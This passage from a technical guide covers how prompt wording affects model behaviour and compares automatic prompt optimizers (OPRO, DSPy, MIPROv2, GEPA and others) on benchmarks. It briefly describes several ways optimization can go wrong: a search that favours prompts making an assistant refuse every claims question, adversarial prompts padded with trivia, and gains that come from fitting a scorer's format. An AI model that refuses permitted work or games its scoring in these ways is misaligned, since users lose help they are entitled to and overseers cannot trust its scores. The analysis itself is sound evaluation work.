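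Customers can also ask for things the system prompt forbids. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested how strictly worded a rule needs to be for models to follow it despite such requests. Average compliance rose from 78.3% with a simple statement of the rule to 93.2% with a stricter one, then fell to 85.0% with the strictest. GPT 5.4 rose from 98.4% with the simple version to 100% with the second. Qwen 3 235B improved at each step, from 33.1% to 70.6% to 82.0%, while DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% with the second version to 41.1% with the strictest. These versions differ in force as well as wording, but a maintainer would probably consider them the same rule. Depending on the model, making the rule against promises sound firmer could make Eva less likely to follow it.

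### Comparison with task accuracy

The evidence doesn't show whether rewording a prompt changes refusals, values and bias more or less than it changes accuracy. The largest shift in this section, from no refusals to 84%, exceeds the 76-point maximum that Sclar and colleagues found for accuracy, but the rewording that produced it changed what the question seemed to ask. With paraphrases closer in meaning, refusal rates shifted by between half a point and 13 points.

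Opinions and factual answers can be roughly compared by how often they change under rewording. Across ten paraphrases, the two models in Röttger's test contradicted themselves on 23% and 37% of the statements. In Hua and colleagues' study, which used human graders, correctness changed on 27% of the questions across 12 templates. These figures are similar, but the models and templates differ, and an answer to a science question can be wrong in a way that an opinion can't. A fair comparison would use the same models and paraphrases for both. The BBQ study comes closest because it measured accuracy and bias on the same prompts, and both changed enough to alter the models' rankings.

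Some recent commercial models look steadier. GPT 5.4 nearly always followed the system prompt in both versions above, and gpt-5.6-terra rarely refused under any of five phrasings. The yes-no experiment is a reason for caution, since several of the newest models had scores that looked neutral despite a strong preference.

### Trials needed to see a rare failure

Spread in percentage points is also a poor measure of behavior that should never fail. If Eva promises a payout in 1% of risky conversations under one wording and 3% under another, the spread is only 2 points, but Eva makes improper promises three times as often under the second wording.

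Failures this rare are easy to miss. Suppose Eva should refuse every demand for a promise, and a tidier version of the prompt makes 1% of those refusals fail. The probability of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent trials is $1-0.99^n$. To make it at least 95%, the team needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

or about 300 trials. With only 100, the team would see no failures 37% of the time and might conclude that the new wording is safe. Even 300 trials without a failure don't prove that the rate is zero, only that it is probably below 1%. Testing ten wordings this way takes 3,000 trials. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 trials per wording for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference.

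The trials also have to differ. If the model always picks the most probable token, sending the same demand 300 times counts as only one trial. The team needs many demands from different kinds of customers, because failures may cluster around a few ways of asking.

The judge's errors matter more as failures become rarer. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of proper refusals, 300 trials with three real failures will also produce about three false alarms. A person can read all six flagged replies in a few minutes. Missed failures are harder to deal with, because nobody reads those replies. If the judge catches only 80% of real failures, the team needs 373 trials instead of 299. Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its verdicts, so Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Weng and colleagues, who count a changed safety verdict only when it exceeds the judge's normal variation between runs.

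A team can run fewer trials by concentrating on difficult cases, such as a customer who has just lost a claim and keeps pressing for a guarantee. If Eva fails 5% of the time on those, 59 trials give the same 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That 5% describes only the difficult cases, so the team would need to know how common they are before estimating how often Eva fails in ordinary use.

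## Letting a program search for the prompt

A failed test shows that a prompt needs work, but it rarely shows which words would fix it, so people usually edit and retest repeatedly. In automatic prompt optimization, a program does this instead. It proposes some prompts, scores them on examples, keeps the best and repeats. A language model, called the proposer model, usually writes the candidate prompts.

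Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, state the goal formally. Let $f(x; \theta, p)$ be the answer that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to input $x$ under prompt $p$, and let the loss $\ell$ measure how far that answer is from the correct one, $y$. The program looks for the prompt with the lowest average loss:

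$$p^* = \arg\min_p \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i; \theta, p),\, y_i\big).$$

Prompt search changes only the text and leaves the model's weights $\theta$ frozen, unlike fine-tuning, which searches over $\theta$. There are too many possible prompts to test them all, and without access to the model's internals, an optimizer can't compute a gradient to guide changes to the wording. Optimizers therefore differ mainly in how they choose the next prompt to try.

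The user has to supply data, a metric and a budget. The data are inputs, with correct answers if the metric needs them. It's best to divide them into three parts: items the proposer may see, validation items for choosing between prompts, and test items that the search never uses. The budget is often a number of rollouts. A rollout is one run of the application on one input, plus the scoring of its output.

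### Two rounds on the topic sorter

Acme's topic sorter makes a small example. The starting prompt, A, only asks "Which policy is this message about?" In the first round, the proposer sees A's failures and writes two candidates:

- B adds "Reply with only the policy's name."
- C adds "Anything that runs on a battery goes under electric car."

The table shows which of six validation messages each prompt gets right. All the results are invented. D and E belong to the second round.

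| Message | Correct topic | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote for my hatchback, please | car | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Do you cover scooters? | two-wheeler | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Is my motorbike insured abroad? | two-wheeler | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| How much is cover for a Tesla? | electric car | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| I charge my van at home. Am I covered? | electric car | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
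| Can I insure an electric scooter? | two-wheeler | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Score | | 2/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |

Prompt A fails on scooters and motorbikes because the model replies in full sentences, which Acme's software can't read. Prompt B fixes that. Prompt C corrects the errors on electric cars but sends the electric scooter to the wrong policy. The program keeps B, which has the highest score, and discards the others.

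In the second round, the proposer receives B's two failures. D adds "A Tesla is an electric car" to B, and E adds "Cars and vans that run on a battery go under electric car." E gets everything right, so the program returns E after 30 rollouts.

On 200 new messages, E might get 176 right, or 88%. The score drops partly because six messages can't represent everything customers ask. Choosing the prompt with the highest score also inflates that score. A prompt with a true accuracy of 80% gets all six messages right 26% of the time. Among ten such prompts with independent results, at least one gets a perfect score 95% of the time. A longer search tries more prompts, so it needs more validation data to avoid picking one that scored well by chance.

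### OPRO

The proposer above worked from failures. In OPRO, short for Optimization by PROmpting, it works mainly from scores. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, introduced the method at Google DeepMind. (They are not the team that studied unstated requirements.) Each step goes as follows:

1. The program assembles a meta-prompt, which is a prompt about prompts. It contains the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, three sample problems, and a request for a new instruction that scores as high as possible.
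2. The proposer answers the meta-prompt eight times, with enough randomness to produce varied instructions.
3. The target model, which will run the finished prompt, tries each new instruction on a fixed sample of training problems.
4. The program adds the new instructions and their scores to the list, drops all but the best 20, and starts again.

The meta-prompt lists the instructions from worst to best. This order worked better than the reverse or a random one, perhaps because the text near the end of a prompt influences the proposer most.

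The main experiment scored instructions on about 260 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. At the default of 200 steps, the search could test 1,600 instructions, which would require more than 400,000 answers. The best-known instruction it found is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With this instruction, Google's PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of the test problems, compared with 71.8% for the standard phrase "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no instruction. On another model, text-bison, the best optimized instruction reached 68.5%, only 2.9 points above the best human-written one.

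On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, OPRO's instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than 5 points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison. The largest gains were around 50 points. Much better models have since replaced both, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The GSM8K figures are also slightly inflated, because the paper's table lists the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models. A user who keeps the test items out of the search couldn't choose a prompt that way.

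Most of the improvement came early. By the sixth step, the search had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2% on the training sample. The famous instruction appeared a hundred steps later, at step 107, and scored 80.2%, solving about five more problems.

The experiments also show that the program has to test every candidate, because an instruction that combines the meaning of two others can score lower than both. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%. Yang and colleagues point out that "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" combines the meaning of that instruction and the standard phrase, yet it scored 49.4%.

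### Weak proposers

OPRO depends on a proposer that can infer from a list of scores what makes an instruction good. Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, repeated the GSM8K experiment with smaller models, each acting as both proposer and target. On three of the four, OPRO's instruction did worse than "Let's think step by step". The largest loss was on LLaMA-2-70B, where accuracy fell from 39.4% to 28.0%. OPRO's instruction did better on the fourth, LLaMA-2-7B, raising accuracy from 24.3% to 29.8%, and on the larger Gemini-Pro, from 71.3% to 76.9%.

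For both LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-70B, the search selected the instruction "The correlation is present", which is unrelated to arithmetic. The proposers apparently failed to infer what the task required. But each model served as both proposer and target, so the experiment can't fully distinguish a poor proposer from a target that gains little from any short instruction.

Zhang and colleagues also reworded the meta-prompt. With LLaMA-2-13B, final accuracy ranged from 10.4% to 31.2% across four versions. An optimizer's results therefore also depend heavily on the wording of its own prompt, which its users rarely see.

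### DSPy and its compiler

OPRO improves one instruction, but many applications call a model several times. Eva might use one prompt to work out which policy a customer means, another to write a search query for the policy documents and a third to write the reply. Acme can score the reply, but it probably has no correct search queries to compare the model's queries with.

DSPy, an open-source framework from Khattab and colleagues, deals with programs of this kind. The developer declares the inputs and outputs of each step and supplies a metric for the final result. For the topic sorter, the input could be `message` and the output `topic`. The framework creates a bare starting prompt, such as "Given the fields `message`, produce the fields `topic`." An optimizer then improves the instructions and adds few-shot examples. DSPy's developers call this compiling, by analogy with turning source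 code into a runnable program.

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, identify two difficulties. The optimizer has to propose good text for every step, and it has to work out which step is responsible for the final score, which they call the credit assignment problem. If Eva gives a wrong answer about motorbikes, the search query may be at fault even though the reply matches the documents the query retrieved.

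The simplest DSPy optimizer, BootstrapFewShot, creates few-shot examples and leaves the instructions unchanged. It runs the program on training inputs and records each step's inputs and outputs. When the final answer scores well enough, it saves each step's record as an example for that step. If Eva answers a question correctly, the search query from that run becomes an example of a good query, even though nobody wrote or labeled it. The method treats every step in a successful run as good, so a bad query can become an example if the final answer happens to be right.

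The choice of examples makes a large difference. A variant called bootstrap random search therefore creates several sets, scores the program with each and keeps the best.

### MIPROv2

MIPROv2 searches over instructions and few-shot examples together. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced the original MIPRO, and later papers cite their study for MIPROv2 as well. The algorithm has three stages:

1. It creates several sets of few-shot examples for each step by bootstrapping.
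2. A proposer model writes several instructions for each step. To help it, the program supplies a summary of the data, a description of how the steps fit together and some successful runs.
3. A Bayesian search looks for the best combination of instructions and example sets.

Two steps, each with ten candidate instructions and ten example sets, allow 10,000 combinations. The search uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, like the Bayesian optimizer that chose which requirements to state, and it estimates how much each choice contributes to the final score. It scores each combination it tries on a small batch of training items and periodically scores the most promising one on the full training set. It can only choose among candidates written in advance, so it never uses the scores to write a new instruction.

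The original study used Llama-3-8B as the target model, usually with GPT-3.5 as the proposer. It averaged five runs on each of seven tasks. The table shows test scores for five of those tasks.

| Task | No optimization | Instructions only | Few-shot examples only | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| The same, with extra format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
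| Heart disease diagnosis | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |
| Iris classification | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris, with a misspelled label | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |

MIPRO had the highest average on five of the seven tasks, but its lead on ordinary multi-step questions was not significant. Few-shot examples usually helped more than instructions did. The exception was the task in the second row, where the required form of the answer depended on whether it was a person, a date or a place. A few examples can't cover every such rule. Eva's prompt contains many conditional rules, so optimizing its instructions may be worthwhile even if examples alone would suit the topic sorter.

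In the experiment in the last row, the researchers accidentally misspelled the flower name "versicolor" as "versicolour" in the prompt, and accuracy fell by 35 points with few-shot examples alone. Versicolor flowers make up a third of the original Iris data, so the model was probably copying the misspelling while the scorer marked those answers wrong. MIPRO recovered part of the loss, but a person who read the failures could have corrected the word in a minute.

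Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers could not infer the rules of a complex task on their own. For the task with extra format rules, the search started from a handwritten prompt that stated them. Instruction optimization alone didn't help on the heart disease task, where the starting prompt gave no diagnostic criteria.

### SIMBA

SIMBA (Stochastic Introspective Mini-Batch Ascent) looks for inputs on which the model is inconsistent. As Lesort and colleagues describe it, the optimizer runs the program several times on a small batch of training items, varying the amount of randomness. If the topic sorter files the Tesla message under "electric car" in two runs and "car" in three, that message deserves attention because the model can get it right but doesn't do so reliably.

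A language model then compares the successful runs with the failed ones and writes a rule to add to the prompt. Alternatively, SIMBA adds a successful run as a few-shot example. Lesort and colleagues cite the general DSPy paper and a blog post for SIMBA, not a study devoted to it, so there are no results from its developers to compare with those for MIPRO and GEPA.

### GEPA

A score of 4 out of 6 contains much less information than the replies that produced it. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents an optimizer that uses both. The name stands for Genetic-Pareto, and its two main ideas are to derive new prompts from earlier ones (genetic) and to keep every prompt that is the best on some example (Pareto).

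Besides a metric, the user supplies written feedback if it's available. For code, this could be the compiler's error message. For chess puzzles, Lesort and colleagues told the optimizer whether a move was unreadable, illegal, or legal but wrong, and added advice on what to check. People's written comments on Eva's replies could serve the same purpose.

GEPA repeats these steps until its budget runs out:

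1. Choose a prompt from the pool.
2. Run the program with it on a small batch of training items, and collect the outputs, any reasoning, the scores and the feedback.
3. Show all of this to the proposer, which diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt for one step of the program.
4. Run the new version on the same batch, and discard it if the score doesn't improve.
5. Otherwise, score it on all the validation items and add it to the pool.

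At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation items.

The topic sorter shows how the choice in step 1 works. After the first round, a search that keeps only the prompt with the highest total would discard C, although C is the only prompt that handles the Tesla and the van correctly. GEPA would discard A, because B does at least as well on every message, but it would keep both B and C. B has the top score on four messages and C on three, counting the hatchback for both. GEPA picks prompts in proportion to these counts, so it would choose B with probability 4/7 and C with 3/7. GEPA could then develop C's battery rule further even though C has a lower total than B.

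This feature accounts for about half of GEPA's gain in the paper's test. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA improved the average by 12.4 points, while a version that always rewrote the highest-scoring prompt improved it by 6.1.

GEPA's instructions tend to be long and specific. The starting prompt for one search step was a single line asking the model to write a query from a question and a summary. The optimized version explains what the first search usually misses, warns against paraphrasing the question, and suggests looking for a broader region or a related entity. It is still short compared with MIPROv2's prompts, which include several complete examples and are up to 9.2 times as long.

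### GEPA's results against MIPROv2 and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO changes the model's weights to make an answer more likely when it scores better than other answers to the same question. The table gives test scores for Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

| Benchmark | No optimization | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
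|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, multi-step questions | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer, checking claims | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA, protecting private data | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025, competition math | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

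GEPA led MIPROv2 by 7.0 points on average. On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA scored 65.2 and MIPROv2 scored 58.7, compared with 53.0 without optimization. The abstract puts the lead at more than 10% and gives a 12-point lead on AIME-2025 as its example. That 12-point lead was on Qwen3 8B, where MIPROv2 had lowered accuracy by 7 points, so GEPA's gain over no optimization was less than 5. AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so a 12-point lead amounts to fewer than four problems. The tables don't show how much the results vary between runs.

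GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks, by 6 points on average, but lost on competition math. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark and GEPA between 1,839 and 7,051. The headline claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts is based only on the 678 that GEPA needed to reach its best prompt on IFBench. The whole search took 3,593, about a seventh of GRPO's total, and a user can't know which prompt is best until the search ends. The rollout counts also exclude calls to the model that proposes new prompts.

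GRPO may have needed more training. It gained only 1 point on HotpotQA, and the paper notes that recent reinforcement learning projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The comparison therefore supports using GEPA when rollouts are scarce, but it doesn't show that a prompt can generally replace training.

Qwen3 8B also served as its own proposer, and its scores improved clearly on most benchmarks. So small models are not always poor proposers, though Qwen3 8B had written feedback to work from and is much newer than the models that failed with OPRO.

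GEPA's optional Merge feature combines the best versions of different steps from separate lines of descent. It raised the GPT-4.1 Mini average by 1.1 points. On Qwen3 8B, it lowered the IFBench score from 38.6 to 28.2, well below the unoptimized prompt's score. An optimizer can make a prompt worse, so the final test should include the original.

### Searching for the worst prompt

An optimizer can also test a model's sensitivity to its prompt by searching for instructions that lower the score. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to find an instruction that reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 while keeping the task and necessary information intact. The resulting prompt mixed the normal instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%.

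The prompt asked for the answer in a fixed format with a placeholder, and most replies ended with the placeholder instead of a number, so the model hadn't necessarily become worse at math. The clean prompt contained the same placeholder and didn't cause this problem, so the failure came from combining the placeholder with the trivia. A random sample of ten layouts would probably have missed this combination. Once a search finds one like it, the team can add it to the tests it runs after every change.

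### Keeping what already works

An optimizer that learns only from failures can make the same mistake people do, adding a rule to address the latest complaint and damaging something that worked. Two recent methods also give successes to the component that proposes new prompts.

Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025) introduce a prompt optimizer called TRAS in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*. TRAS uses a model to suggest changes based on the wrong answers and, in a separate request, to identify which parts of the prompt produced the right ones and should stay. It makes each request several times and summarizes the replies, so that one odd suggestion has less influence. On five tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo, TRAS beat an existing optimizer by 3.5 to 11.2 points, and its results varied less between repeated searches on four of the five.

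Accuracy was lower when the second request came in the first or second round, apparently because TRAS was preserving parts of a weak starting prompt. Waiting three or four rounds worked best.

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRACE, which shows the proposer three successes and three failures at a time and rejects any edit that doesn't raise the validation score. After five rejections in a row, it has the proposer shorten the prompt by merging repeated rules and replacing narrow ones with general ones. In the topic sorter, this might turn "A Tesla is an electric car" into a rule about batteries. On five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, GRACE averaged 94.1%, compared with 89.4% for the best competing method. It tried fewer than 80 prompts, while the others tried about 300. Shi and colleagues report each method's best test result, so all the scores are probably slightly higher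 than a user could expect.

### Rewarding stability under rewording

TRAS and GRACE make the search steadier, but the prompt they return may still be fragile when someone rewords it. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) address this in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* by adding stability to the objective. They work at Century Health, which uses models to extract information from medical records. Different teams there often wrap the same model in slightly different prompts.

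For each candidate prompt $P$, their program has a model write paraphrases. It then measures the flip rate, which here means the share of predictions that change between the original and its paraphrases, whether or not they were correct. With equal weights, the score is

$$J(P) = 0.5 \cdot \text{accuracy}(P) - 0.5 \cdot \text{flip rate}(P).$$

A prompt with 90% accuracy and a 20% flip rate scores 0.35. One with 85% accuracy and a 6% flip rate scores 0.395, so the program ranks it higher. The proposer receives both wrong answers and unstable ones when it writes the next candidates.

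The researchers compared this objective with accuracy alone, using three models on three tasks, including identifying a patient's type of multiple sclerosis. The flip rate fell in eight of the nine combinations, but accuracy also fell in seven. Averaged over all nine, the flip rate dropped from 20.8% to 13.4% and accuracy from 71.7% to 68.0%.

In the most dramatic case, where Llama-4 Maverick judged whether a patient's chart supported a request, the flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but accuracy also fell, from 63.3% to 52.7%. On a yes-or-no task like this, a model that always answered yes would never flip, and it would score 50% if half the correct answers were yes. A team that rewards stability should therefore check that the model still gives different answers to different inputs, and set a minimum accuracy.

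Each comparison used only 50 examples, with three repeated searches, and the paper describes no separate test set for the final prompts. The absolute scores are therefore probably too high. The paraphrases also came from a model, so a stable score doesn't guarantee that the prompt will work as well after a different kind of edit, such as a new layout.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also found that prompts with similar accuracy could have very different flip rates. A team without a special optimizer can therefore save the best few prompts from an ordinary search, paraphrase each, and choose the one with the lowest flip rate.

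### What the person still has to do

Even when a program writes the prompt, a person decides what counts as a good one by choosing the data and the metric. If Acme's metric counts only improper promises, the search could favor a prompt that makes Eva refuse every question about claims. This is one reason to score candidates against a full list of requirements, as COPRO-R does. Acme also has to choose the weight on stability, because no optimizer can work out how much accuracy it should give up for steadier answers.

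An optimizer also needs a source for facts and rules. It can learn from failures that the sorter should reply with only a policy's name, but it can't learn Acme's new office hours unless they appear in the data, the feedback or the starting prompt.

Someone then has to read the finished prompt, because optimizers copy details from their training items. GEPA's instructions for search queries, for example, included a harmless sample query about the population of Madeira in 2011. But BootstrapFewShot can copy whole inputs, so if Acme trains on real conversations, one customer's name and policy number could end up in a prompt that the software sends with every other customer's message. A reviewer should remove such details and then run the tests again, because removing them also changes the prompt.

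The reviewer should also compare the new prompt with the old one, line by line, to see what the search removed. For example, the legal department may have added a ban on promises after a single complaint, while none of the training or validation messages includes a request for one. Deleting the ban would not lower the score, so the search could drop it without anyone noticing.

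## Checking whether automatic optimization saves work

The reported gains for MIPRO, GEPA, TRAS and GRACE come from their developers' own tests, on tasks and starting prompts that the developers chose. Other researchers have since tested some of these tools and found that many runs gain little and some make the prompt worse. An optimizer saves work only if its prompt performs well on new inputs, and if running it and reviewing the result take no more work than the editing it replaces.

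### Six optimizers on chess puzzles

Lesort and colleagues ran six optimizers (GEPA, MIPROv2, SIMBA, COPRO, BootstrapFewShot and bootstrap random search) on eight models. The models had to find the best moves in chess puzzles, which a program can score exactly and with almost no computation. The researchers took 1,118 puzzles from the website Lichess and used half for the searches and the other 559 for testing. Each puzzle had one to five moves, and a model had to get every move right to solve it.

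Every search started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Each optimizer ran three times on each model, except that SIMBA couldn't run on Jev 1.13, which picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text. The 141 runs and their evaluation cost about $800, or less than $6 per run.

The table gives the average percentage of test puzzles solved over three runs.

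| Model | Original prompt | Best optimizer | Worst optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | 33.87 (SIMBA) | 27.01 (GEPA) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | 16.28 (GEPA) | 14.49 (MIPROv2) |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | 9.30 (GEPA) | 7.69 (COPRO) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | 10.44 (GEPA) | 8.23 (MIPROv2) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90 | 32.74 (SIMBA) | 28.92 (BootstrapFewShot) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | 12.28 (GEPA) | 10.61 (MIPROv2) |
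| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | 5.90 (SIMBA) | 4.95 (two tied) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | 31.72 (prompt unchanged) | 23.20 (BootstrapFewShot) |

Only the first four models improved significantly, and the largest gain was 7.57 points. GEPA was the worst optimizer for the model with that gain but the best for the next three, so a team can't simply pick the optimizer with the best average.

No optimizer raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average, and BootstrapFewShot lowered it by 8.5 points. Bootstrap random search, which scores its sets of examples before choosing one, returned Luna's original prompt all three times.

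The significance tests are fairly weak evidence for the smaller gains. Of 47 combinations of model and optimizer, 14 passed, but Lesort and colleagues did not adjust for the number of tests, so about two would have passed by chance if optimization did nothing. The tests also compare repeated runs on the same puzzles, so they don't show how well a gain would carry over to new ones. For DeepSeek, Jev and Qwen, the best gain is only ten or eleven puzzles, compared with 42 for Flash Lite.

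The starting prompt was deliberately kept to one plain sentence, so the study shows how much an optimizer can improve it, but not whether optimization can beat a carefully written prompt. The optimizers also ran with default settings and unequal budgets, so more tuning might change their ranking.

Lesort and colleagues then checked whether better puzzle prompts led to better play. Flash Lite, DeepSeek and Qwen each played up to ten moves against the chess engine Stockfish from ten starting positions, three times with the original prompt and three times with the optimized one. Stockfish estimated how much worse each move was than the best one available. The average loss fell by 6% for Flash Lite, 2% for DeepSeek and 1% for Qwen, but none of these changes was significant.

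Thirty short games per prompt are too few to rule out a modest benefit. DeepSeek lost by checkmate in six games instead of nine, and Qwen in nine instead of 14. But a puzzle always contains a winning tactic, and most positions in a game don't, so a prompt that helps with puzzles may help little in games. Acme would have the same problem if it optimized Eva on single questions and then used the prompt for long conversations.

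### Comparisons with prompts people wrote

For most teams, the alternative to an optimized prompt is one already edited by hand. Direct comparisons under identical conditions remain limited, according to *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026). In one of the more careful comparisons, *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested a one-line prompt, a manually engineered prompt, GEPA, and SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of instructions added to the prompt. The table shows test scores on 500 multi-step questions from HotpotQA and 250 competition problems from MATH-500.

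| Task and model | One line | Manual | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 75.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 79.7 | 82.2 | 78.9 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 |

GEPA beat the manual prompt by 3.6 points in both math comparisons. On HotpotQA, no other prompt beat the single-line prompt, and GEPA returned that line unchanged on Qwen. GEPA's two gains on math and SkillOpt's two losses on HotpotQA remained significant after adjustment for multiple tests. Each search ran only once per combination, so another run might have found a better or worse prompt.

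In a pilot on HotpotQA, the researchers started both optimizers from a hand-tuned prompt. GEPA returned the prompt unchanged after ten hours, and SkillOpt rejected all 20 of its proposed edits over 11 hours. A team that has already tuned its prompt may therefore gain less than the improvements reported in studies that started from minimal prompts.

Whether automatic optimization beats a manual prompt that draws on expert knowledge can depend on the model. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), researchers used guidelines from calibration sessions to expand a one-line prompt to about ten lines, while MIPRO expanded it to about 40. On a scale from 0 to 1, the manual prompt raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score by 0.06 and MIPRO's raised it by 0.44. With Sonnet 3.7 using extended thinking, the manual prompt gained 0.09 and MIPRO's only 0.02.

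The most favorable evidence for a team like Acme's comes from customer support. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) used GEPA to optimize the prompts of LLM judges, and the optimized prompts beat the manual ones on every task. One manual prompt was 68.9% accurate, which was worse than always giving the most common answer. The manual prompts were starter prompts, however, so the comparison doesn't show how GEPA would do against an expert's finished version. Judges are also a good fit for optimization because people can label which verdicts are right.

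### Gains that come from format

Giummarra and colleagues examined DeepSeek's gain on MATH-500 question by question. GEPA's prompt fixed 18 wrong answers and made four correct ones wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model had originally reached its output limit before giving a final answer. In the other six, its answer had been equivalent to the correct one but in a different form, such as "106" instead of "106°". The researchers found no case in which the new prompt visibly corrected wrong reasoning.

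Making an answer complete helps the user, but adding a missing degree sign may affect only the score. If Acme's metric rejects harmless variations, an optimizer will use its budget to remove them. The team should fix the scorer before starting a search, or it may pay for a long prompt that mainly works around a scoring error.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, also found that whether optimization worked depended on format. They ran six methods, including one of their own, three times each on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below a plain prompt with no examples.

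The results are less random than the title suggests. On the one task that required a structured evaluation in JSON, every method scored higher on average than the plain prompt, by up to 6.8 points. The model could produce that structure but didn't do so by default. On the other three tasks, the best gains were between 0.6 and 1.1 points. If all 18 runs on the JSON task improved the prompt, then about 35 of the other 54 runs, or 65%, made it worse.

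Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest a test that costs about $5 and takes ten minutes. A team generates 10 to 20 candidate prompts, scores them on 20 held-out questions, and starts a full search only if the best one beats the plain prompt by more than 2 points. This rule separated the one success in their study from the three failures, but four tasks are too few to validate it. When answers are simply right or wrong, one lucky answer out of 20 adds 5 points, enough to pass the 2-point threshold, so the team should rescore the winner and the plain prompt on fresh questions.

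### Overfitting

A prompt overfits when it does well on the examples used in the search but not on new ones. Overfitting can be severe when the search has very little data. In *BayesPO* (2026), a search on six examples added a length rule that wasn't part of the task, and accuracy fell from 81% to 49%. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA searched with 30 training examples and its prompts scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the original. The test had only 50 questions, but a 28-point drop is much too large to be explained by that alone.

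A small validation set can also fail to show which prompt is better. Two prompts in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) each got 16 of 24 validation examples right, but their scores differed by 8.3 points on 120 new examples.

Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for how large a gain can appear by chance. Suppose an optimizer compares $k$ candidates with the original on $n$ items, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score difference from item to item. Even if no candidate is better, the best one will appear to gain about

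$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}.$$

For SkillOpt on DeepSeek's math problems, $\sigma$ was 0.24, $n$ was 50 and $k$ was 20, which gives an expected false gain of 8.3 points. The measured gain was 6 points during the search but only 0.4 on the test set. Quadrupling the validation set would halve the expected false gain.

A larger validation gain doesn't guarantee a gain on the test set. On HotpotQA with Qwen, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on 100 validation items and then lost 3.2 on the test set. The formula accounts for lucky selection, but not for a rule that improves answers to the validation items and worsens others. With DeepSeek, SkillOpt added a rule to include qualifying phrases, so the model might answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the scorer expected "8,211".

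A longer search can make overfitting worse. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tripled the budget of a simple search on math problems, which raised validation accuracy but lowered test accuracy. On IFBench, the chosen prompt scored 96.7% on validation and 51.5% on the test. Overfitting may not explain the whole gap, since the test questions may have been harder and the comparison gives no validation score for the original prompt.

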